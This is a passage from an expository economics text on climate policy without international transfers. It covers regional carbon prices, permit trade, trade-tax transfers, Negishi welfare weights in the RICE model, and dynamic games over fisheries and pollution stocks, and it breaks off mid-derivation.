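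Budolfson and Dennig, in *Optimal global climate policy and regional carbon prices*, applied the same reasoning to twelve world regions. Their planner weights everyone equally, makes no transfers between regions and has logarithmic utility. With a single global carbon price, industrial emissions in 2035 are 6.5 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 11.7 billion with no climate policy. When prices can differ between regions, emissions fall to 5.1 billion tonnes. The United States' share of emissions falls from 15 per cent to zero, while India's rises from 9 to 15 per cent. These figures depend on a central set of assumptions about who bears damages and abatement costs within each region. Under other assumptions, the United States' share is 4 or 6 per cent when prices differ.

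Revenue from a worldwide carbon tax could in principle fund the missing transfers between countries. But Hourcade and Gilotte, in a chapter of *Environmental Markets*, observed that all official proposals up to then would have let each country keep the revenue it collected. A uniform tax of that kind equalises marginal abatement costs across countries without the transfers that would justify equalising them.

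### Paying for cuts in another country

Many economists resisted the result because unequal marginal costs look wasteful. Sheeran (2006), in *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions? A Note*, explains the intuition by tracing the result to one critical assumption. Chichilnisky and Hammond (2016), in *The Kyoto Protocol and Beyond*, explain that the constraint that matters requires each country to consume exactly what it produces, after abatement costs. This constraint is meant to exclude gifts, but it also prevents trade between countries. A rich country cannot offer goods in return for the right to emit more, and a poor one cannot sell emission permits it does not need.

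This is a serious restriction, because trade could benefit both countries. In the example with unequal costs, the rich country spends 52.5 units of resources to produce 5.25 units of the public good. If it instead paid the poor country 2 units of resources to produce each of these, it would spend 10.5 and save 42. The poor country would spend 5.25 of the payment on the extra production and keep the other 5.25. Consumption would rise from 117.5 to 159.5 in the rich country and from 11.75 to 17 in the poor one, while the public good would stay at 23.5.

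Chichilnisky and Hammond prove that a permit market can always achieve a gain of this kind. Let country $i$ start with emissions $E_i^0$, output $Y_i^0$ and consumption $C_i^0$, where output is what remains after abatement costs. The countries fix total emissions at the old level and open a market in which a permit costs $p$. Each country receives permit revenue of $pE_i^0$, enough to buy back its old emissions. Its consumption after trade is

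$$C_i = C_i^0 + (Y_i - pE_i) - (Y_i^0 - pE_i^0)$$

Firms choose their emissions to maximize $Y_i - pE_i$. They could have kept their old emissions, so the first bracket cannot be smaller than the second. So no country's consumption falls, and a country gains unless its firms' old emissions were already the most profitable choice at that price.

The proof applies to any starting point, including the restricted planner's optimum. That optimum is efficient only if countries cannot pay each other for cuts. Chichilnisky and Hammond cite a 1993 estimate by Weyant that international permit trade could reduce the cost of controlling emissions by a third or more.

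Their theorem holds total emissions fixed, although cheaper abatement usually makes deeper cuts worthwhile. In the example, each further unit of the public good would now be worth 7.5 times what it costs in the poor country. The theorem also assumes a single consumption good. With many goods, permit trade changes the prices at which countries trade other goods, and Chichilnisky and Hammond note that some countries could lose more from those price changes than they gain from the permits.

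Permit trade does not remove poverty either. The poor country still consumes 17 units to the rich country's 159.5, even though the country that can produce the public good most cheaply now produces all of it. If abatement costs are the same from the start, as in the first example, the countries gain nothing from trading permits, and the whole loss from the lack of transfers remains.

A planner can also use permits to redistribute. A poor country that receives more permits than it needs can sell the surplus, and the buyers' payments are then partly a transfer. Budolfson and Dennig make a more modest proposal, which is to use the restricted planner's optimum to decide how many permits each region gets and then let the regions trade. Rich regions would pay poor ones to cut more, carbon prices would converge, and no region would have to accept less than it had before trade. But they warn that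 in some developing countries the richest fifth of the population might capture most of the money. *Side Payments or Exemptions* also favours payments, suggesting that exempting developing countries from an agreement is a less direct and less efficient way to treat them fairly.

### Hidden transfers through trade

Economists have had a similar argument about taxes. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government that has to raise money through distorting taxes should still keep production efficient, so that the economy could not produce more of one good without producing less of another. The theorem requires that the government tax away pure profits and be free to set any commodity taxes. Economists often invoke it to support free trade, taxing goods where people consume them, and taxing capital income where the investor lives.

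Keen and Wildasin (2004), in *Pareto-Efficient International Taxation*, pointed out that the proof of the production efficiency theorem relies on a single government budget. Countries have separate budgets, so the theorem does not apply to the world as a whole. A tariff that distorts production may be worthwhile if it moves revenue to a government that needs it more. Equal marginal abatement costs are also a case of production efficiency, because they minimize the total cost of the world's abatement. With both tariffs and abatement, the planner may accept some waste in production because it cannot compensate the losers directly.

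Separate budgets do not always lead to this waste, however. Keen and Wildasin's working paper *Pareto Efficiency in International Taxation* (2000) explains how trade taxes can transfer money between governments without distorting production or consumption. Suppose a country exports 100 units of a good that costs 10 per unit to produce. Its government pays exporters a subsidy of 1 per unit, so the good reaches the border at a price of 9. The importing country charges a tariff of 1 per unit, so its buyers pay 10, as they would without either policy. Production and consumption do not change, but the exporting government has paid 100 and the importing government has received 100. A subsidy on imports and a matching tax on exports would move money the other way.

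With more countries, a planner needs more traded goods to direct the money. Keen and Wildasin prove that production efficiency remains desirable if the countries' patterns of imports and exports differ enough. Roughly, this requires at least as many traded goods as countries. Two countries that trade at all must trade at least two goods, so the condition always holds for them. Keen and Wildasin therefore warn against drawing general conclusions about international taxation from two-country models.

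The paper's example has three countries and two goods. Countries A and B both import a good from country C. A's government is very short of revenue, B's is less short, and C's has plenty. If C subsidises its exports and the importers charge matching tariffs, some of the money goes to B, which needs it less than A. The planner can direct more of it to A by giving B a higher tariff, since B then imports less and A imports more. But producers in B then receive a higher price than producers elsewhere, so world production is no longer efficient. With several goods, the planner should give every country the same relative tariffs and vary only their overall level, because varying the relative tariffs as well would not help to move revenue.

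Edwards analysed these hidden transfers as gains from trade in government revenue. Edwards (2003), in *Gains from Trade in Tax Revenue and the Efficiency Case for Trade Taxes*, found that when governments cannot make direct transfers, trade taxes would typically be part of an efficient arrangement, while production would often remain efficient. Edwards (2005), in *Gains from Trade in Government Revenue and Pareto-Efficient International Taxation*, concluded that efficient arrangements distort world production only in special cases. Edwards also called the case for ruling out direct transfers "not compelling". Edwards thus accepts Keen and Wildasin's point that the old theorem does not settle the matter, but sees much less room for deliberately inefficient production.

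The same reasoning weakens the argument for unequal marginal abatement costs. Chichilnisky and Heal's model has one private good and no trade, so the planner cannot use trade taxes to transfer resources between countries. If countries traded enough goods and a planner could set their tariffs and subsidies, it could compensate poor countries through trade and have every country abate at the same marginal cost. This planner could do nearly everything the global planner can, even though each country would formally have its own budget. The loss from missing transfers will therefore be much smaller in a model that gives the restricted planner these powers, even if countries are just as unequal.

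Carbon taxes can also shift income between countries. According to *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, taxing the supply of energy benefits energy exporters at the expense of importers. Taxing demand instead favours countries that are relatively good at energy-intensive manufacturing. The transfers needed to offset these effects run in nearly opposite directions, so how much a country should receive depends partly on whether governments tax supply or demand.

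Whether a planner should have to do without transfers depends on why governments make so few of them. Keen and Wildasin think this is partly due to a lack of information. A government cannot tax its citizens according to their true abilities because it does not know those abilities, and Keen and Wildasin expect similar difficulties between countries. d'Autume, Schubert and Withagen (2016), in *Should the Carbon Price Be the Same in All Countries?*, accept this explanation for individuals but not for governments. They think politics limits transfers between governments, since voters would probably object to sending large sums abroad.

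Petrol taxes differ widely, from 13 per cent of the pump price in the United States in 2012 to 41 per cent in the United Kingdom, and d'Autume and colleagues ask whether countries should still have a common carbon price. In their model they should if governments can make transfers between countries, even when governments must use distorting taxes to pay for public services. Each country's fuel tax then has one part for local pollution, another for raising revenue and a third for carbon, and only the carbon part has to be the same everywhere. Without transfers, poor countries should probably pay less for carbon, but d'Autume and colleagues caution that different carbon prices may redistribute little income and waste a good deal.

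Governments already move some money across borders, including through channels that few people would call aid. Keen and Wildasin give the example of the foreign tax credit. When an American company paid tax on its profits abroad, the United States reduced the company's domestic tax bill by up to the same amount, in effect transferring revenue to the foreign government. The credit did not distort where companies invested, but it was poorly targeted because it applied to investment in rich countries as well as poor ones.

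## How much should each country's welfare count in the planner's sum?

The planners in the worked examples so far gave every country's welfare the same weight. With other weights, the best plan changes even if the countries and their budgets stay the same. Take again the rich country with 170 units of resources and the poor one with 30, each with the payoff $\ln C_i + \ln B$. Let $s$ be the poor country's share of the total weight. The restricted planner then maximises

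$$(1-s)\ln C_R + s\ln C_P + \ln B$$

where $C_R$ and $C_P$ are the consumption of the rich and the poor country. If $s$ is at least 0.3, the plan asks the poor country for nothing, and the rich country provides $B = 170/(2-s)$ units of the public good. The last two columns of the table give the losses in equivalent consumption.

| Poor country's share of the weight | Public good | Rich country's consumption | Poor country's consumption | Loss from non-cooperation | Loss from missing transfers |
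|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 113.3 | 56.7 | 30 | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 141.7 | 28.3 | 30 | 33.8% | 44.3% |

All three plans are Pareto efficient within the separate budgets. Such plans make up the Pareto frontier, and the weights determine which point on it the planner chooses. Giving countries equal weight is utilitarian, in the sense of counting every person equally, only if their populations are equal. If the poor country had four times as many people as the rich one, its utilitarian weight would be 80 per cent of the total weight.

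A global planner would provide 100 units of the public good under any of these weights and divide the other 100 between the countries in proportion to them. With transfers, the weights therefore affect only who consumes. Without transfers, they also affect how much of the public good the countries provide. (The split is this clean only because utility is logarithmic.)

With a weight of 30 per cent on the poor country, the loss from missing transfers is zero, even though the rich country consumes more than twice as much. The weights are in the same 70 to 30 ratio as consumption, so an extra unit of consumption adds the same amount to the planner's sum in either country. These are the Negishi weights, and much of climate economics relies on them.

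### Why climate models use Negishi weights

Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that economists can find a competitive equilibrium by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility. They have to choose the weights so that each person's spending matches that person's budget. The weights that do this are inversely proportional to the marginal utility of consumption:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{u'(C_i)}$$

Under logarithmic utility, a country's weight equals its consumption.

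The definition is circular because the weights depend on the optimum, which itself depends on the weights. Modellers therefore guess the weights, solve the model, recalculate the weights from the result and repeat. If we start from equal weights in the example, the plan leaves the rich country with 56.7 units and the poor one with 30, so the poor country gets 34.6 per cent of the weight in the next round. Its share falls to 30.9 per cent in the round after that and settles at 30 per cent.

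*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) explains how Negishi weights came into climate economics. In the 1990s, Nordhaus and Yang built RICE, a model of the climate and several regional economies. A planner who counted everyone equally would have moved large amounts of consumption or capital from rich regions to poor ones, which they considered politically unrealistic. They also wanted a single carbon price, so that the world would cut emissions at the lowest cost. Negishi weights achieve both aims, because they remove any gain from transfers and, by the Chichilnisky–Heal condition, equalise marginal abatement costs. Other well-known models, including MERGE, REMIND and WITCH, also use them.

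Negishi's own weights are constant, with one number for each participant. In RICE, regions grow at different rates and do not lend to each other, so constant weights would not keep the value of extra consumption equal across regions in every period. Nordhaus and Yang therefore recalculated the weights for each period $t$:

$$w_{it} = \frac{v_t}{u'(c_{it})}$$

Here $c_{it}$ is consumption per head. The factor $v_t$ is the same for all regions and gives future consumption less weight because people in the future will be richer.

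### Objections and a defence

The most common objection is that the weights value rich people's welfare more than poor people's. In Lang's version of RICE, the weight on an African's welfare in 2025 is about one seventieth of the weight on an American's. RICE's utility function makes the weights more unequal than consumption, so a seventyfold gap in weights corresponds to roughly a seventeenfold gap in consumption per head. Stanton (2010) objects in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, and that most users of the models have never heard of the weights.

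Stanton also pointed out that RICE is inconsistent in how it treats inequality between generations and between countries. It discounts benefits to future generations partly because they will be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The same reasoning applies to an American and a Nigerian alive today, but the Negishi weights cancel it out.

A more technical objection to weights that change over time is that they distort how much each region saves. Suppose utility is logarithmic and everyone discounts future welfare by 1.5 per cent a year. People whose consumption grows by 4 per cent a year will then discount future consumption at about 5.5 per cent, and people whose consumption grows by 1 per cent at about 2.5 per cent. The time-varying weights replace both rates with a single rate in between, so the planner makes the fast-growing region save more than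 its people would choose, and the slow-growing region less. Both regions could be better off with their own saving rates, so the result isn't Pareto efficient. Negishi's constant weights avoid this problem because they affect only the division of consumption between regions.

Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2021), in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, show that the time-varying weights also obscure a reason for carbon prices to differ between countries. Hotelling argued that the price of a non-renewable resource has to grow at the rate its owner could earn elsewhere. By the same argument, a country's carbon price should grow at that country's discount rate. If two countries start with the same price but discount at 5.5 and 2.5 per cent, the first country's price will be about 1.8 times the second's after twenty years. An efficient policy therefore cannot keep the two prices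 equal at all times, even if the planner has no interest in redistribution.

Nordhaus defends the weights by saying they were never meant as an ethical judgement. Lang reports that Nordhaus described the maximisation as a purely algorithmic way to find a market outcome, with no compelling ethical force if the distribution of resources is itself unacceptable. This answers the charge that RICE treats Africans as less important. But that market outcome includes an efficient worldwide carbon price, which does not exist, so the model does not describe the world as it is. Anyone who recommends that price to governments also needs an ethical argument for it, which Negishi's theorem does not provide.

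Another defence is that economists can separate efficiency from fairness by first finding the efficient amount of abatement and then leaving redistribution to other policies. This works in the example above, where the efficient amount of the public good is 100 units however the countries divide the rest. It fails in general because richer people are usually willing to pay more for abatement, so the efficient amount depends on who has the money. In such cases, the Negishi amount is efficient only if the redistribution never happens.

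Transfers may well never happen, but that doesn't justify the weights either. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's article, argues that a good policy counts everyone's utility equally even if redistribution is impossible. Lang similarly argues that if transfers are impossible, modellers should add this to the planner's constraints and choose the weights separately, on ethical grounds.

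### When do equal weights raise the carbon price?

A planner who cares more about the poor could want a higher or lower carbon price, because climate change hits poor countries hard but a carbon price also costs them money. Lang works out which effect is larger when there is a rich North, a poor South and no transfers between them.

Suppose first that both regions must have the same carbon price $p$. Let $d_i$ be the damage that region $i$ avoids when the world cuts one more tonne. If the price rises slightly, both regions cut more, and $q_i$ is region $i$'s share of the extra cuts. Each extra tonne costs $p$ wherever it takes place, so $q_i$ is also the region's share of the extra cost. The Negishi planner counts only money and sets the price equal to total avoided damage, $p = d_N + d_S$. The utilitarian planner multiplies each region's benefits and costs by the marginal utility of its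 people:

$$p = \frac{u'_N d_N + u'_S d_S}{u'_N q_N + u'_S q_S}$$

Marginal utility is higher in the South, so its damages count for more in the numerator and its costs count for more in the denominator. The utilitarian price is therefore higher than the Negishi price if and only if the South's share of the benefits exceeds its share of the costs:

$$\frac{d_S}{d_N} > \frac{q_S}{q_N}$$

The cost shares depend on how steeply marginal abatement cost rises in each region. If that cost rises steeply in the South, a higher price produces few extra cuts there and costs the South little.

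Suppose the North has 3 billion people, the South has 4 billion, and each northerner consumes four times as much as each southerner. The North's economy is then three times as large, and with logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth four times as much in the South. Suppose also that an extra tonne of emissions costs each region 20 dollars, and that a one-dollar rise in the price brings three extra units of cuts in the North and one in the South. The table shows the three plans, with cuts measured in these units.

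| Plan | Price in the North | Price in the South | Total cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $40 | $40 | 160 |
| Utilitarian weights, one price | $57 | $57 | 229 |
| Utilitarian weights, two prices | $100 | $25 | 325 |

Utilitarian weights raise the uniform price here because the South suffers half of the damage but pays only a quarter of the cost. If damage were proportional to the size of the economy, at 30 dollars in the North and 10 in the South, the South would bear a quarter of both. The utilitarian price would then be 40 dollars, the same as the Negishi price, despite the fourfold gap in consumption. Inequality therefore affects the uniform price only when the South's share of the damage differs from its share of the cost. Greater inequality then raises the price further if the South's damage share is larger, and lowers it further if its cost share is larger.

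When prices can differ between regions, utilitarian weights are more likely to increase total cuts. The condition becomes

$$\frac{u'_S}{u'_N}\cdot\frac{d_S}{d_N} > \frac{q_S}{q_N}$$

and inequality now helps to satisfy it. The South's price is always below the Negishi price and the North's is always above it, so the world cuts more if the North's extra cuts outweigh the South's smaller ones. With damages of 30 and 10 dollars, the prices would be 70 dollars in the North and 17.50 in the South, and total cuts would be 42 per cent higher than under Negishi weights. This plan doesn't reduce emissions at the lowest cost in money, but it does so at the lowest cost in welfare that is possible without transfers.

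Choosing weights for a uniform price resembles choosing a voting rule. Each region has a price it would choose for the whole world if it cared only about itself. With damages of 20 dollars each, the North would choose 27 dollars and the South 80. The Negishi price of 40 is the average of these two prices when votes are proportional to the size of each region's economy, and the utilitarian price of 57 is the average when they are proportional to population. Lang calls these rules "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote". The correspondence holds only if marginal damage is constant and abatement opportunities are proportional to the size of the economy. For the utilitarian price, utility must also be logarithmic.

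### When the damage comes later

Greenhouse gases do most of their damage decades after their release, so today's carbon price has to reflect how rich the victims will be. Anthoff's *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement* (2011) extends the condition for abatement without transfers to a stock that builds up over time. With weights $w_i$, and with $d_{j\tau}$ for the damage that a tonne emitted at date $t$ does in country $j$ at a later date $\tau$, it can be written as

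$$w_i\,u'(c_{it})\,MAC_{it} = \sum_{\tau \ge t} \beta^{\tau-t} \sum_j w_j\,u'(c_{j\tau})\,d_{j\tau}$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor for welfare. As in the one-period version, marginal abatement costs are proportional to consumption per head under utilitarian weights and logarithmic utility, so they converge if poor countries catch up.

Growth also affects the uniform price, as Lang shows with a model in which abatement happens now and the damage follows fifty years later. Southerners initially outnumber northerners by 3.7 to 1, and northerners are 3.2 times as rich. If damages are proportional to income and both populations are constant, the two sets of weights lead to the same price. If the South's population grows by 2 per cent a year, the utilitarian price is about 22 per cent higher, because many more southerners will suffer the damage. Faster economic growth in the South usually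 has the opposite effect, because it makes the victims less poor.

### Results from RICE

The theory does not determine the direction, so Lang calculated the optimal policies in a 2010 version of RICE with twelve regions. The table gives the results when the planner discounts future welfare by 1.5 per cent a year. Prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| | Negishi weights | Utilitarian weights, one price | Utilitarian weights, regional prices |
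|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025 | $25 | $29 | $5 to $338 |
| Total industrial emissions, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 3,815 | 3,629 | 3,032 |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |

The utilitarian uniform price is about 15 per cent higher than the Negishi price, but this lowers total emissions by only 5 per cent and peak warming by 0.07°C. With regional prices, emissions are 21 per cent lower than under Negishi weights. The discount rate affects the uniform price much more than the weights do. If the planner discounts future welfare by only 0.1 per cent a year, the Negishi price rises from 25 to 100 dollars, and the utilitarian uniform price is 21 per cent above that.

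The regional prices in 2025 are 338 dollars in the United States, 199 in the European Union, 32 in China, 10 in India and 5 in Africa. The American price is nearly seventy times the African one, which matches the gap in marginal utility. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions but fall by more elsewhere. Rich regions lose overall because they pay for most of the extra abatement, although after 2150 every region consumes more than under Negishi weights.

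Budolfson and Dennig also found that regional prices lower emissions. But as Lang notes, their single-price benchmark comes from a model in which everybody consumes the world average, so it is not quite the Negishi solution.

The higher uniform price in RICE is due almost entirely to Africa, which has the highest marginal damage there relative to the size of its economy and the fastest population growth. A uniform price chosen for Africa's benefit alone would be 64 dollars in 2025, compared with 30 dollars for the United States and 7 for Russia. When Lang removed Africa from the utilitarian sum, the carbon price fell to almost exactly the Negishi level. Peak warming returned to 3.00°C when Lang instead gave Africa the same temperature damage function as the United States.

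The 15 per cent therefore depends heavily on how RICE estimates the damage in one region, and it isn't evidence that poor countries in general want a higher price. India's preferred price is 29 dollars, about the same as the United States', and China's is 13. The European Union, which is rich, would choose 63 dollars, partly because its marginal abatement costs rise steeply and other regions would make most of the extra cuts.

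### A 45 per cent increase with a different meaning

Bourany (2023), in *Climate Change, Inequality and Optimal Climate Policy*, reports a bigger effect. In a model of 68 countries, the best uniform carbon tax is about 75 dollars a tonne if the planner can make transfers between countries and about 110 dollars, roughly 45 per cent higher, if it cannot.

Bourany's 45 per cent and Lang's 15 per cent measure different things. Lang compares two planners who cannot make transfers and who use different welfare weights, while Bourany compares a planner who can make transfers with one who cannot. Bourany's figure is therefore closer to a comparison of the global and restricted planners, but it measures a difference in taxes rather than a loss of welfare. Bourany's planner without transfers must also set the same tax everywhere, unlike the restricted planner. In Bourany's model, countries trade oil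 and gas, so a carbon tax also changes fuel prices, whereas the regions in Lang's model do not trade.

Bourany's tax has three parts:

$$\text{tax} = \text{social cost of carbon} + \text{supply redistribution} + \text{demand distortion}$$

Bourany's carbon tax has three parts. The first is the social cost of carbon, which is the worldwide damage from one more tonne. Without transfers, Bourany weights each country's damage by the marginal utility of its people relative to the world average. This roughly halves the social cost, from 100 dollars to 50, because damage in money is largest in rich economies, where a dollar matters least. The second part reflects the fall in the world price of fuel that the tax causes, which hurts exporters and helps importers. The third part reflects who has to cut back on energy. Rich countries use the most, so much of the burden falls on people who can bear it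 easily, which is a reason for a higher tax.

The optimal tax can rise when the social cost of carbon falls, as it also does in the example with 3 billion northerners and 4 billion southerners. If we weight each region's 20 dollars of damages by its marginal utility relative to the average person's, the social cost of carbon falls from 40 dollars to about 37. The welfare cost of each dollar spent on abatement falls proportionally more, to about 65 cents, because the North does three quarters of the extra abatement. Dividing 37 by 0.65 gives the utilitarian price of 57 dollars.

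The 45 per cent figure is provisional. Bourany's May 2025 draft describes its quantitative results as preliminary and reports them inconsistently. In the introduction, the effect on energy demand is much larger than the effect on fuel suppliers, but in the results section the two largely offset each other.

If taxes can differ between countries, Bourany's planner taxes poor countries less, as Lang's does. Both results come from the lack of transfers, since d'Autume and colleagues found that distortionary taxes alone would not justify different prices.

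### Inequality within countries

Lang and Bourany treat everyone in a region or country as equally rich, which hides a great deal of poverty. Kornek, Klenert and colleagues (2021), in *The social cost of carbon and inequality*, study how the carbon price depends on what governments do about inequality at home. Suppose a government redistributes so that each household always keeps the same share $\theta_h$ of national consumption. With logarithmic utility, a household's welfare is

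$$\ln(\theta_h C) = \ln\theta_h + \ln C$$

The shares only add a constant, so domestic inequality does not affect the planner's carbon price. If a government instead lets climate damage fall mainly on its poorest households, each tonne emitted reduces welfare more. The harm is the same wherever the tonne is emitted, so the appropriate carbon price tends to rise in every country, including those that protect their own poor.

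Inequality can also lower the best uniform tax. Belfiori, Carroll and Hur (2024), in *Unequal Climate Policy in an Unequal World*, study households instead of countries, with a planner who cannot move resources between them. The best tax rate rises with income, but if everyone must pay the same rate, it should be below the standard level, where the tax equals the damage. Lang's condition suggests a reason. Poor households often spend a larger share of their budgets on energy than rich ones, so their share of the cost of a uniform tax can exceed their share of the benefit.

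How governments spend the revenue therefore matters for the choice between a uniform carbon price and prices that differ by country. *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*, a 2025 paper by Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues, proposes two ways to combine carbon pricing with lower inequality, according to a summary by CES, an economics research centre in Paris. Countries could adopt a uniform price and make moderate payments to the poorest countries. If they will not make such payments, they could agree on different prices and have each government redistribute the revenue among its own citizens.

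## How does a stock that builds up over time change the gap?

Countries that share a stock such as atmospheric carbon or a fishery have to weigh a benefit today against effects over decades. They also have to predict what the others will do during that time, and the gap between equilibrium and optimum depends heavily on those predictions.

### What one more unit of the stock costs

Suppose each unit of a pollution stock does damage worth $\gamma_i$ a year to country $i$, however large the stock is. The stock decays at a rate $\delta$, so a unit emitted today leaves $e^{-\delta t}$ units after $t$ years. With a discount rate of $\rho$, the unit costs the country

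$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\gamma_i e^{-\delta t}\,dt = \frac{\gamma_i}{\rho+\delta}$$

Country $i$, acting alone, counts only the damage to itself, so it emits until the last unit is worth $\gamma_i/(\rho+\delta)$ to it. A planner who weights countries equally adds up the damage to all of them and sets emissions so that the last unit is worth $\sum_j \gamma_j/(\rho+\delta)$.

With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and decay of 0.1 per cent a year, the total discounted damage from an emitted unit is 62.5 times its annual damage. If 5 per cent decayed each year, the total would be about 15 times the annual damage. Slow decay therefore makes each unit more harmful, but it doesn't change the share of the harm that a country ignores. Each of ten identical countries still ignores nine-tenths of it, as in a one-period game.

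When each unit of emissions does the same damage regardless of the size of the stock, a country does not need to forecast other countries' emissions, because they do not change the harm its own emissions do. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether countries commit to their emissions in advance. If each unit does more damage when the stock is larger, the harm from emitting today depends on how much every country emits later.

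### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two countries that fish the same waters. In the version with logarithmic utility, the countries catch $c_1$ and $c_2$ from a stock $x$, and what they leave grows into the next period's stock:

$$x' = (x - c_1 - c_2)^g$$

The exponent $g$ is below 1, and the unfished stock equals 1 by choice of units. Each country gets utility $\ln c_i$ and discounts next period's welfare by a factor $\beta$. In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, a country's catch depends on the current stock of fish, not on the other country's past actions.

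Let $a = g\beta$, and suppose that both countries always catch a fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1 per cent larger today, each catches 1 per cent more today, $g$ per cent more in the next period, $g^2$ per cent more in the one after, and so on. After discounting, these gains add up to $1 + a + a^2 + \dots = 1/(1-a)$ per cent, so the stock is worth $\ln x/(1-a)$ to each country, plus a constant. Country $i$ therefore chooses its catch to maximise

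$$\ln c_i + \frac{a}{1-a}\ln(x - c_1 - c_2)$$

It stops fishing when another fish is worth as much in the sea as on the deck:

$$\frac{1}{c_i} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1}{x - c_1 - c_2}$$

Both countries satisfy this condition if each takes the share $(1-a)/(2-a)$. A joint manager would count the value of the remaining fish to both countries, which doubles the right-hand side. The total shares are then

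$$\text{acting alone: } \frac{2(1-a)}{2-a} \qquad\qquad \text{joint management: } 1-a$$

If $a = 0.9$, two countries acting alone take 18.2 per cent of the stock each period, compared with 10 per cent under joint management.

Over many periods the difference compounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stock under separate management settles at about 18 per cent of its level under joint management. The countries take almost twice the share of the stock but eventually land only a third as many fish. The loss from non-cooperation is about 30 per cent in equivalent consumption from any starting stock, even after counting the larger catches at the beginning. The gap widens as more countries take part. *Fish Wars* extends the game to any number of participants, and in the logarithmic case five countries acting separately take 36 per cent of the stock each period and ten take 53 per cent, while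 a joint manager would take 10 per cent in either case.

The countries in this model overfish because each expects the other to take 9.1 per cent of any additional stock in every period. Neither enjoys having fish in the sea for its own sake, so the overfishing does not come from ignoring the other's enjoyment.

Suppose instead that each country commits at the start to a schedule of tonnages and sticks to it however many fish there are. A country that leaves a fish behind can then catch all of its offspring itself. With $y$ for the stock left after fishing, it compares a fish today with $g y^{g-1}$ fish in the next period:

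$$\frac{1}{c_{i,t}} = \frac{\beta g\, y_t^{\,g-1}}{c_{i,t+1}}$$

When catches are a constant share of the stock, this gives $y = ax$. The countries leave 90 per cent of the stock and take 10 per cent, the same shares a joint manager would choose.

Economists call an equilibrium of such commitments open-loop. If countries instead follow rules that depend on the current stock, and each rule is a best reply to the others from every stock level, the equilibrium is Markov-perfect. In the fish war, the whole loss comes from Markov-perfect play. The open-loop equilibrium is still not a good forecast, because a fleet that finds half the fish it expected is unlikely to keep to its planned catch, and its rivals know this.

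### Two countries and a pollution stock

Pollution differs from fishing because the stock itself does harm. The standard model comes from van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's 1992 article and from Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*. Each of $n$ identical countries chooses its emissions $E_i$ to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\left[mE_i - \tfrac{1}{2}E_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma S^2\right]dt$$

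where the stock $S$ grows by total emissions and shrinks by $\delta S$ a year. A country that ignored the damage would emit $m$. Another unit of emissions brings it a benefit of $m - E_i$, and another unit of the stock costs it $\gamma S$ a year. Damage per unit therefore rises with the stock.

In the long run, total emissions just replace what decays, so each country emits $\delta S/n$. Its marginal benefit must equal the cost it attaches to another unit of the stock. This cost is proportional to $S$, and with $\kappa$ for the factor of proportionality the long-run stock is

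$$S = \frac{m}{\delta/n + \kappa}$$

Cooperation and the two kinds of equilibrium differ only in $\kappa$:

| | Cost factor $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | $n\gamma/(\rho+\delta)$ |
| Open-loop equilibrium | $\gamma/(\rho+\delta)$ |
| Linear Markov-perfect equilibrium | $\gamma/(\rho+\delta+(n-1)b)$ |

In the linear Markov-perfect equilibrium, every country cuts its annual emissions by $b$ when the stock is one unit larger. To find $b$, Dockner and Long assume that each country's lifetime welfare is a quadratic function of the stock, substitute it into the equation for optimal behaviour and match the terms in $S^2$. For $n$ countries this gives

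$$(2n-1)b^2 + (\rho+2\delta)b = \gamma$$

and $b$ is the positive solution.

For two countries with $m = 10$, a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $\gamma = 0.0025$ and no decay, the equation gives $b = 0.025$. The table shows the outcomes if the countries start with a clean environment.

| | Cooperation | Open-loop | Linear Markov-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run stock | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Each country's initial emissions | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
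| Each country's lifetime payoff | 97 | 31 | −500 |

The open-loop stock is 100 rather than 50 because each country ignores the damage it does abroad. Without decay, the open-loop stock is always $n$ times the cooperative one. The further increase from 100 to 200 is strategic. If one country emits another unit, the stock rises and the other country offsets part of the increase by emitting less. This response works like additional decay of 2.5 per cent a year, so each country divides its damage by 5 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. A country also gains less from cutting its emissions, because its neighbour then emits more. If neither country ever emitted, each would have a payoff of 0. Their payoffs in this equilibrium are negative, so both are worse off than if they had no industry at all.

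The strategic effect is large in the example above but small in a stylised calibration to carbon dioxide from *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026). The calibration has five equal powers, a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and decay of 0.1 per cent, with damage set so that cooperation leads to a long-run stock of 1.0 trillion tonnes of carbon. The formulas above then give 3.6 trillion tonnes in the open-loop equilibrium and 3.7 trillion in the linear Markov-perfect one. The reactions of the other four powers add only about 0.12 percentage points to a combined discount and decay rate of 1.6 per cent, so almost all of the excess pollution comes from ignoring damage abroad. The strategic effect is large only when $b$ is large relative to the discount rate, which happens when countries are patient or damage rises steeply with the stock.

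### Could the other countries react the other way?

Under the linear rule, polluting benefits a country because others cut back when the stock rises. A rule under which they emitted more would discourage pollution. Following Tsutsui and Mino's work on competing firms, Dockner and Long showed that the pollution game also has equilibria with non-linear rules. Under some of these, emissions rise with the stock near its long-run level.

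Let $\varphi'$ be the slope of each country's rule there, that is, the change in its annual emissions when the stock is one unit larger. The cost factor becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma}{\rho+\delta-(n-1)\varphi'}$$

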